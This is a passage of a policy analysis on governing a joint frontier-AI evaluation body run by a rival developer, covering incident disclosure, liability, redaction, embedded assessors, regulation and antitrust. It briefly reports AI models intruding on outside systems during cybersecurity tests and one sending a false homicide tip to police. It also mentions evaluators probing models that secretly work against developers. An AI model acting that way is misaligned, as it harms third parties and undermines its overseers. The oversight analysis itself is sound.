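The developers then went public at different times. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta said it had learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Google confirmed three cases only in September. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, Google said it had seen no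 need for a public announcement because its model had done no damage, and that it had made sure the three companies knew.

Critics told The Record that Irregular's own report gave no dates or total number of incidents and did not name the people responsible for the repairs (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). The British institute had named the models, counted the incidents, given times and promised an independent review. The operating contract should require at least that much. It could give A 24 hours from discovering an incident to tell the technical officer, every member whose model was involved, and any affected outsider it can identify. If A does not warn the outsiders, the technical officer should, because at least one organisation affected by the past incidents had not noticed the intrusion itself.

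Who pays for an incident is the least settled question. Calcalist reports that Irregular said it had notified affected parties and had no evidence of harm to its customers' systems. Neither Irregular nor the developers have said whether any victim is considering legal action, so the case offers no precedent for sharing the cost.

Suppose Company B's model does $4 million of damage to an outside firm during a test in A's laboratory. If the contract caps A's liability at a year's fees, which come to $3 million under the payment terms suggested earlier, somebody else has to find the remaining $1 million. The outside firm never agreed to a cap and may not be able to tell who was at fault. The joint body should compensate it first, with insurance for the purpose, and then recover the money from the member responsible:

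- A pays in full, without a cap, if it skipped an agreed containment step;
- B pays if it concealed what it knew about its model's abilities;
- the joint body bears the loss if its technical officer approved the risk and A followed the plan.

A might reasonably object that unlimited liability would encourage it to test too cautiously. It could deny models internet access even where a realistic test needs it, and the resulting low scores would make the models look safer than they are. Making A fully liable only for steps it skips, and leaving approved risks with the joint body, reduces that incentive. This division also gives A and B a reason to blame each other, so the contract should name an independent investigator before the first test and give that person the complete logs.

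## Who controls the findings and their publication

Complete logs are of little use to the public if Company A decides who can read them. If the contract's only provision on publication is that the joint body "will publish its results," it leaves open who can see the raw results, who writes the conclusion, who can delay or redact it, and who can publish it or alert an authority. A company with all four rights could suppress a bad result without breaking the contract.

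### Four rights and who should hold them

| Right | Operator | Board and its technical staff | Tested developer | Neutral reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See raw results | Only for the tests it runs | Staff see everything; directors see finished findings | Its own model's results, at the same time as the staff | Anything it asks for |
| Write the conclusion | Describes the method and gives the counts | Staff write the finding, using the board's threshold | Adds a signed reply | No part |
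| Delay or redact | No | No | May ask, with a reason | Decides |
| Publish or alert an authority | May raise an alarm | Staff publish on a fixed date; the technical officer can alert an authority | May publish its own results | Publishes if the staff miss the date |

The neutral reviewer is a person or small firm that has no ties to any member and can handle dangerous information safely. The joint body should name the reviewer before the first test and pay them a flat fee.

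If A received the results first, it could repeat a run with unfavorable results before anyone else knew about it. The technical staff should therefore get the logs as soon as a test ends. The directors don't need the logs, which would show four competitors exactly what B's model can do.

A's testers should describe what they did, because they know it best. The technical staff should then write the finding. Directors may send the finding back once, with written reasons, but may not edit it.

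A finding should also include more than a yes or a no. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR based its agreement on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A board that asked only whether the model was safe would have missed this criticism.

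Evaluators must also be free to reach no conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the models Apollo has assessed for deception and sabotage, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A joint body should publish such refusals too, and give the reason for each. Otherwise a developer could quietly persuade an evaluator to abandon a test that was going badly.

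The board can keep its authority over publication by approving a schedule in advance. Reports should then go out without a vote. If each report needed a majority, any two of the four directors left after A's recusal could block its publication.

Disclosure also shouldn't depend on someone choosing to ask for it. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. METR published reviews of two sections of the risk report that autumn.

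The technical officer should be able to alert an outside overseer on the same day, without a vote. The contract should not restrict any warning that the law requires.

### Legitimate secrets

Some details of the findings would help attackers or competitors. The contract can protect these details by allowing redactions of how a model did something, but not of whether it did it.

| Secret | What the report may leave out | What it must still state | How long the secrecy lasts |
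|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological detail | The organism, the questions and the model's answers | Whether the model gave more help than the threshold allows | Indefinitely, with a yearly review |
| Security weakness | The flaw and the product that contains it | How many working attacks the model found, and how serious they were | Until the owner repairs it, or 90 days |
| Trade secret | Architecture, training methods and unannounced features | The score, the verdict and the effort spent on elicitation | Until the developer discloses it |

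A developer could fairly object that criminals can learn which model to try even from a verdict published without details. If the model is already on sale, the reviewer might give the developer 30 days to add safeguards before publication, provided the outside overseer has the full report from the start. The objection is weaker for an unreleased model, because criminals would first have to steal it.

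A reviewer needs to see the redacted text to judge a redaction. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

A report with no redactions can still omit much of the evidence it relies on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on, but noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR obtained answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark every place where such evidence had influenced its own conclusions. The technical staff should also mark where non-public evidence has influenced their findings.

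For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control.

The public report begins with a statement that, except where noted, METR's conclusions did not depend on any important information that the companies had redacted. Readers therefore don't have to guess whether a conclusion without a note depends on such information. A joint body could adopt the whole procedure, provided that an independent evaluator, not Company A, wrote the private reports.

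### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would send embedded evaluators, which it calls embedded assessors. Anthropic had announced similar arrangements a month earlier. The table compares what each evaluator examines and the main limit on its work.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
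| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
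| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |

OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

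*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

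Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI can see it before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

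These terms are fairly strong for released models but much weaker for internal ones, where the committee can read about a danger but the public can't. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The ban on publishing therefore covers the stage where some of the most serious findings are likely to appear.

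Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo says in the announcement, quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

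Apollo separately agreed to publish facts it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, before publishing this. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

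The rule helps keep rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI a lot of control over facts that nobody wrote down. In a joint body, the neutral reviewer should decide whether a fact has enough support. The tested developer could have two working days to correct it, and the evaluator could then use it.

### Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many safety researchers say the agreements fall far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where employees message one another.

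If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Few employees are likely to try this so soon after OpenAI dismissed three researchers. Those researchers, who are not neutral, see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

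OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that assessors have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the work as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

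That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't address the complaint about the promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo had said that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access but later accepted less. Members of a joint body should therefore define access in the contract as a list of systems, records and people, because "employee-like" is too vague.

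### Anthropic's terms with METR and SecureBio

Anthropic's October arrangement gives METR much broader rights. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

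UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking oversight, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily.

SecureBio has far weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. But SecureBio's rights evidently vary by agreement, since it has published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and says it will publish independently of developers when necessary.

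A joint body can prevent developers from negotiating weaker publication rights for their own models by putting those rights in its membership rules. The members should settle the wording early. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and later, in an account carried by NDTV, that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

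METR's handling of the February risk report is also worth copying. Anthropic was expected to change the report's text after the review. METR published its original review along with an updated one that anticipated the changes, and promised another if the final wording materially affected its opinions. If METR had published only the updated review, readers might not have known what was wrong with the first version of the report.

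### What changes when the operator is a developer

If OpenAI removes too much from Apollo's report, Apollo has a reason to object. A right to complain about redactions would be useless to A if it tested its own model, because A would gain nothing by announcing that it had withheld something.

Some of the terms that protect METR would do harm if the board gave them to A, the developer under contract. Editorial control, one of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, keeps Anthropic from softening METR's findings, but it would let A write the conclusions about its rival B. A right to publish without permission would let A release bad news about B in the week of B's launch. A should therefore not publish, quote or advertise with a rival's results until the joint body has published them. It also can't review B's redactions, because it would have to read B's secrets to do so.

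METR's terms at Anthropic are a much better fit for the independent evaluator that tests A's models. But the board should sign that contract, so that A can't end the evaluator's access after a bad report.

### A failed test fourteen days before release

Company A plans to release a model on 15 June, and the board has hired a non-profit to test it. On 1 June the model breaks into 13 of 20 simulated networks, or 65%. The board's standard requires extra safeguards at 60%, and A hasn't built them.

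| Date | What happens | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The non-profit sends out the count and the logs | Technical staff, neutral reviewer and A's head of safety, all at once |
| 2 June | The technical officer confirms that the non-profit tested the right version | The outside overseer |
| 4 June | A's time to contest the facts runs out | Technical staff, non-profit and reviewer |
| 5–8 June | The technical staff rerun the disputed tasks | A, non-profit and reviewer |
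| 9 June | The staff write the finding, and A asks for redactions | A, non-profit and reviewer |
| 11 June | The reviewer rules on the redactions, and A submits its reply | Directors from B to E |
| 12 June | The joint body publishes | The public |
| 15 June | A had planned to release the model | |

The directors from companies B to E hear about the findings late because those companies could use the news to plan around a delay to A's launch. They have nothing to decide before then, since the schedule and the threshold are already fixed. If the danger is urgent, the outside overseer already knows about it.

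A can contest the model version, the set-up or the scoring, but not the threshold. The non-profit can contest any correction to its count. B, C, D and E cannot contest the finding, because they would benefit from a harsher one.

A objects that three of the networks the model broke into were easier than the test plan required. Leaving them out would give 10 of 17, or 59%, which is just low enough to avoid the safeguards. The technical staff agree that the set-up was wrong, so they repair the three networks and run the model on them again. It breaks into two, bringing the total to 12 of 20, or 60%. The staff also check the seven failed attempts for faults, since A had no reason to contest those, and find none.

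A replies that another run could easily have produced 11. This is true, but the board's rule for inconclusive results still requires the safeguards. As the parties still disagree, the joint body publishes:

- the finding of 12, with the original 13 and the reason for the change;
- A's reply in its own words, and any dissent from the non-profit;
- a list of redactions, with the reviewer's reason for each.

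A asks the reviewer to remove the number of successful break-ins and the name of a security product that the model defeated. The reviewer leaves the number in but withholds the product's name for 90 days.

The report should give readers enough context to judge the dispute. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes six kinds of context: who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, its methods, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the evaluation.

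A could still release the model on 15 June if the joint body has no power to stop it, although its customers would know about the result. A is more likely to postpone the release, and a gap in the contract could then leave the result unreported. If the contract requires only a "final report on each released model", A could withdraw the model on 10 June, adjust it slightly, give it a new version number and submit it again. Nobody would owe a report on the version that failed, because A never released it.

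A might then pass by luck. If the model has a 65% chance of breaking into each network, independently of the others, it has about a 24% chance of scoring below 60% in a test of 20. With three more tests, A has a 56% chance of getting at least one such score, even if it hasn't improved the model.

The contract should therefore tie publication to the date of the test. If A postpones the release, the joint body could hold the report for up to 90 days to protect an unannounced product, and then publish it whether or not A has released anything. Reports on later versions should list all the earlier results. If A ever runs such a test itself, requiring publication only for "final" tests would be just as risky as requiring it only for "released" models, because A could call the run on 1 June a rehearsal.

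### Signs of suppression

The joint body should keep a public register of every test, with the date it began, the date of the report and the number of redactions. It can use a code for an unannounced model. The register would help outsiders to notice several signs:

- **Repeated delays.** Reports on rivals take two weeks, but those on A's models take two months, and each extension comes with a new reason.
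- **Unexplained redactions.** Passages are missing without a category or an end date, or "trade secret" covers a score.
- **Reports only on rivals.** The joint body publishes eight reports in a year and none on A, which released three models.
- **Tests without a result.** A test begins, but the register never shows a report or a refusal to reach a conclusion.

Some of these have innocent explanations. For instance, A's models may take longer because a smaller team tests them. The neutral reviewer can check by reading a year's unredacted reports and comparing the redacted passages with the published ones. If the redacted passages are consistently worse for A, the reviewer should publish a summary of them and send the full versions to the outside overseer.

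## What outside oversight can hold the operator to

An outside overseer can hold Company A accountable only if it can get the facts, judge them, demand an answer and impose a consequence. The neutral reviewer can send the overseer unredacted reports, but an operating contract can't give it the skill to understand them or the legal power to act on them.

Suppose A needs Company B's vote to renew its contract, so it tests B's new model with very little elicitation. A reports six break-ins when a serious effort would have found 13. B is happy with the result, and the other directors don't know anything is wrong. The table shows what each kind of outsider could do about it.

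| Overseer | Get the facts? | Judge them? | Demand an answer? | Impose a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the board | Yes, as far as its contract gives access | Yes, if it employs skilled testers | Only through the board | No, it can only report or resign |
| Government testing institute | Can test B's model itself, if B agrees | Usually | Can ask | No |
| Regulator | Can require logs and interviews | Depends on its staff | Yes, by a deadline | Fines, orders or loss of a licence |
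| Courts | Yes, but only after somebody sues | With expert witnesses | Yes, under oath | Damages and orders, often years later |
| Legislators | A committee can summon people and papers | Rarely without help | Yes, in public | New laws, usually too late for this case |
| Journalists and the public | Published reports and leaks | With help from researchers | Only by embarrassing A | Lost customers and reputation |

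Only the regulator could do all four without waiting for a lawsuit, but it may lack staff who can tell a weak test from a thorough one. Individual legislators can ask questions, as House Democrats did when they wrote to OpenAI about its dismissed researchers, but only a committee can issue a subpoena.

The most common difficulty for outside overseers is getting the facts. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the tests, who pays and what the public sees. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers had done 68% of them in-house, and some of the outside evaluators took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. An auditor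 hired by the joint body's board would still be working for developers, though for a group of them rather than a single one.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA, the brokers' regulator on which SAFA's founders based their plan, is a private body that a public agency supervises. It writes rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms, examines the firms and punishes those that break the rules. Its board has more public governors than industry governors, and the firms elect some of the industry governors. FINRA takes no tax money and charges firms fees based partly on their income and trading. It accounts for fines separately from its operating budget.

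The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA in four ways:

1. **Rules.** FINRA submits each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with securities law. Some changes, including fees, take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. It can also amend FINRA's rules itself.
2. **Discipline.** A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.
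3. **Inspection.** SEC staff examine FINRA's work and can demand its records.
4. **Sanctions.** The SEC can censure FINRA, restrict what it does, remove an officer or director, or suspend or revoke its registration.

The range of sanctions matters because the SEC would rarely want to close FINRA. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, for failing to act against dealers who coordinated their prices on the Nasdaq market. The NASD kept operating, but it agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

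FINRA also works under contract. Stock exchanges have legal duties to police their own markets, and many pay FINRA to do some of the surveillance. An exchange that does this still answers to the SEC if the surveillance fails. A joint body should accept the same rule, so that its board can't excuse a bad test by blaming A. But FINRA doesn't trade shares in competition with the firms it watches, so its contracts are no precedent for letting a rival do the work.

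### The case against FINRA, and the case for it

FINRA's critics say it is too close to the industry. FINRA and the NASD examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, and Madoff had once chaired Nasdaq. FINRA replied that Madoff had run the fraud through an advisory business outside its jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction over that business and also missed the fraud. FINRA's own 2009 review found that its staff had also missed chances to uncover a fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford.

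Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private company. It can end a broker's career, yet the federal freedom of information law doesn't apply to it. In November 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A joint body would face the same objection if Congress gave it the power to exclude developers from a market without giving it a supervisor.

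The defence of FINRA is that it can hire specialists, update detailed rules and examine thousands of firms at the industry's expense, while the SEC corrects its mistakes. This is a good argument for brokerage, but the point about the number of firms is much weaker for frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a framework OpenAI had proposed, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. With so few, it suggests, government-run assessments might be both faster and more independent than a new private system.

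### What a body without an SEC lacks

SAFA's founders plan to do without a public supervisor. SAFA could therefore set a threshold that suited its founders without any agency's approval. A developer that objected to a finding would have to appeal within SAFA or go to court.

Expulsion from a voluntary evaluation body would also matter much less than expulsion from FINRA. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. A developer expelled from the evaluation body could still sell its model, and one that expected a bad finding could leave.

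A contract can fix some of this. The members can give an outside panel the right to inspect A's work, hear appeals and suspend A. They can also agree that any member who leaves must still accept publication of every test already begun. They can't give the panel power over developers that never joined, or stop themselves from later agreeing to abolish it.

### Which laws and commitments apply

| Instrument | Position in late 2026 | What it provides | Could A assess B under it? |
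|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | An external auditor or evaluator for each company | Possibly, since the accord leaves "independent" undefined |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit of compliance | Perhaps, if neither has a financial interest in the other |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill in a House committee in September | An audit against the developer's own framework | Perhaps, on the same condition |
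| FRONTIER Act, verification | The same bill | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation | No, because A is part of the AI industry |
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Access, evaluations, orders and fines | Not as an expert appointed by the Commission |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Government tests before and after release | No, since CAISI does the testing |

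The accord is the weakest of these. Under it, each company promises an internal team, an external auditor, and an independent committee of directors to receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

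The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on an "independent external auditor or evaluator". B could try to satisfy that clause by citing the tests A runs for the joint body, since A is external to B. The members should rule this out in writing. Otherwise five developers could each claim an independent assessment while relying entirely on one another.

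After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, Trump's Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional", VandeHei and Allen report. The declaration is a strong political warning, but it doesn't create a penalty. The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its plans may be clearer by February 2027.

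CAISI is much better at finding facts. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI's agreements allow evaluations both before and after a model's release. According to The Next Web, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that developers never released. CAISI could catch A's weak test by testing B's model itself. But companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and CAISI cannot issue subpoenas or block a release. Its leadership also depends on politics, since the White House removed a new director, who had come from Anthropic, after four days.

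The time CAISI has with a model is just as uncertain. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. If A used the first three weeks for the joint body's tests and CAISI waited for the results, CAISI would have one week left to check them, so A and CAISI should start at the same time.

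The European Commission has the strongest powers over the developers themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, evaluate the model and require access to it, including to its source code. It can order the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but they must be independent of every AI model provider, so A would not qualify.

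These powers apply to A as a developer, not as the joint body's operator. If A relied on a mild joint-body test to show its own model was safe, the Commission could ask for the logs. It would have no obvious reason to look at A's test of B unless B relied on that test for the same purpose.

### Could a rival pass the legal tests of independence?

Under Illinois law, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also requires a developer's safety framework to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the results. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer,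 whichever is later.

This rule would exclude an auditor that owned shares in B. It might not exclude A, which owns nothing in B but would profit if B's customers left, because a ban on having a financial interest in B doesn't clearly cover an interest in B's failure. The state attorney general could argue that a direct competitor isn't an "independent" third party, and would probably have the better argument, but naming competitors in the rule would be safer.

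The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains both the narrow rule and a broader one. A large developer may not hire a third party for its yearly audit if either has a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models, which A could easily show.

The broader rule applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. To get a licence, an assessor would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and the department would have to revoke the licence if the assessor lost that independence. A would fail the independence requirement, and a joint body governed by five developers would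 very likely fail it too.

A licensed assessor also could not subcontract the tests to A, because the bill applies the same conflict-of-interest rules to subcontractors. If the bill passes, the joint body could still test models for its members, but the largest members would need someone else to do the assessment the law requires. Before signing a two-year contract with A, members should decide whether they want to pay for both.

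Two California bills from 2025 addressed the same question. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Both bills belonged to a two-year legislative session, so a drafter should confirm whether either was enacted, and in what form, before citing it as law.

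The FRONTIER Act isn't law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names Illinois SB 315 among the state laws the bill is meant to override. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act before 2028, the first Illinois audit might never take place.

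### How large the penalties are

Under the assumptions used earlier for its pay, Company A could lose $57 million in delayed sales if it reports honestly on its own model. The table compares that loss with the largest penalties in these laws.

| Penalty | Maximum | What it would take to match $57 million |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | $3 million per violation | 19 violations |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and verification | $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 57 days |
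| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 6 days |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Turnover of $1.9 billion |

The Illinois figure comes from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, written before the governor signed the bill. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it.

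On these figures, only the European fine is clearly large enough for a company of A's size. All four depend on somebody discovering the violation, and none punishes a weak test as such. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would commit an offence if it knowingly gave a false impression of its risk assessments in the report it must publish with each new model. A could therefore be liable for publishing a result on its own model that it knew was misleading, but it might break no law by putting too little effort into testing B.

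The bill also provides for emergency orders. A licensed assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding, for 90 days at a time. The developer could challenge the order before a judge. A joint body has no comparable power, so its technical officer should know which authority to contact.

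### What antitrust law allows

Courts may apply antitrust law to a joint body before they apply any AI law. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a situation quite similar to Company A's. An executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device was also vice-chairman of the society's relevant committee. His company arranged for the committee to receive an enquiry about the kind of device a rival had begun to sell, and he helped shape the answer. The company's salesmen then used the answer to tell customers that the rival's device was unsafe.

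The Court held the society itself liable, even though it had gained nothing, because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. By close analogy, if A used the joint body's name to fail B's model unfairly, B could sue the joint body as well as A. A successful antitrust plaintiff in the United States receives three times its loss, so a loss of $57 million would lead to an award of $171 million, nearly three times the joint body's annual budget of $60 million.

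The members also have to be careful about what they tell one another. A joint body needs delivery dates, test results and details of new abilities, which competitors could use to coordinate launches or prices. The rule that directors see only finished findings reduces this risk, and so does keeping release plans with the technical staff. Because A needs some of this information to run the tests, a firewall is also an antitrust precaution.

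Agreeing to delay releases is much riskier. If the board sets a safety threshold in advance and each developer decides for itself what to do about a bad result, courts would probably weigh the standard's benefits against its harm to competition. If the five directors vote that nobody will release a model before March, they have agreed to restrict supply. Courts usually condemn such agreements without weighing the benefits, and safety may be no excuse. In 1978 a national engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, reasoning that Congress should decide whether competition in a trade is too dangerous.

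This is why people disagree about a waiver. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers pause together when a model fails a dangerous-capability test, and they named competition law as one of the main obstacles. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield were more optimistic in 2021. They examined how EU competition law applied to many forms of cooperation on AI safety and suggested ways to reduce conflict between the two.

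Supporters of a waiver can reasonably argue that without one, lawyers will advise companies to avoid even useful cooperation. Opponents can answer that a broad exemption would protect the cartel that Cohere's chief executive complained about. US law already offers two partial solutions. The Justice Department will say in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. A 2004 statute protects standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government. It doesn't protect the companies taking part, and the body must be open and balanced, so one that admits only three founders may not qualify.

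Shared testing against a fixed threshold probably doesn't need an antitrust waiver, but a collective slowdown does unless a government orders it. FINRA has an advantage over a body without a supervisor, because courts have sometimes exempted conduct from antitrust law when the SEC actively supervises it.

### What developers did with outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether companies act on the risks that outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

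The researchers then classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For each, they looked for a public company response that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

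They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about one in five, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include risks that companies addressed, because a developer that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study also covers only findings that evaluators published, so it leaves out faults that a developer and an evaluator resolved privately before release. The researchers had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently.

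Even so, the study is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding led to anything. A joint body could correct this more easily than most problems in the field. It could copy the timetable in the FRONTIER Act, which gives a developer 14 days to say what it will do about an assessor's recommendations and the assessor another seven to say whether that is enough. The joint body should publish both responses, and its technical staff should test the fix. For A's own model, the independent evaluator should decide whether A's response is enough.

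### Where oversight fails

**The overseer relies on the operator's data.** The logs of the weak test on B would satisfy a regulator because they are complete and accurate. An operator can also supply false records. In 2011 the SEC ordered FINRA to improve its internal controls after the head of its Kansas City office had staff meeting minutes altered hours before SEC inspectors received them. It was the third time in eight years that an employee of FINRA or the NASD had given the SEC altered or misleading documents.

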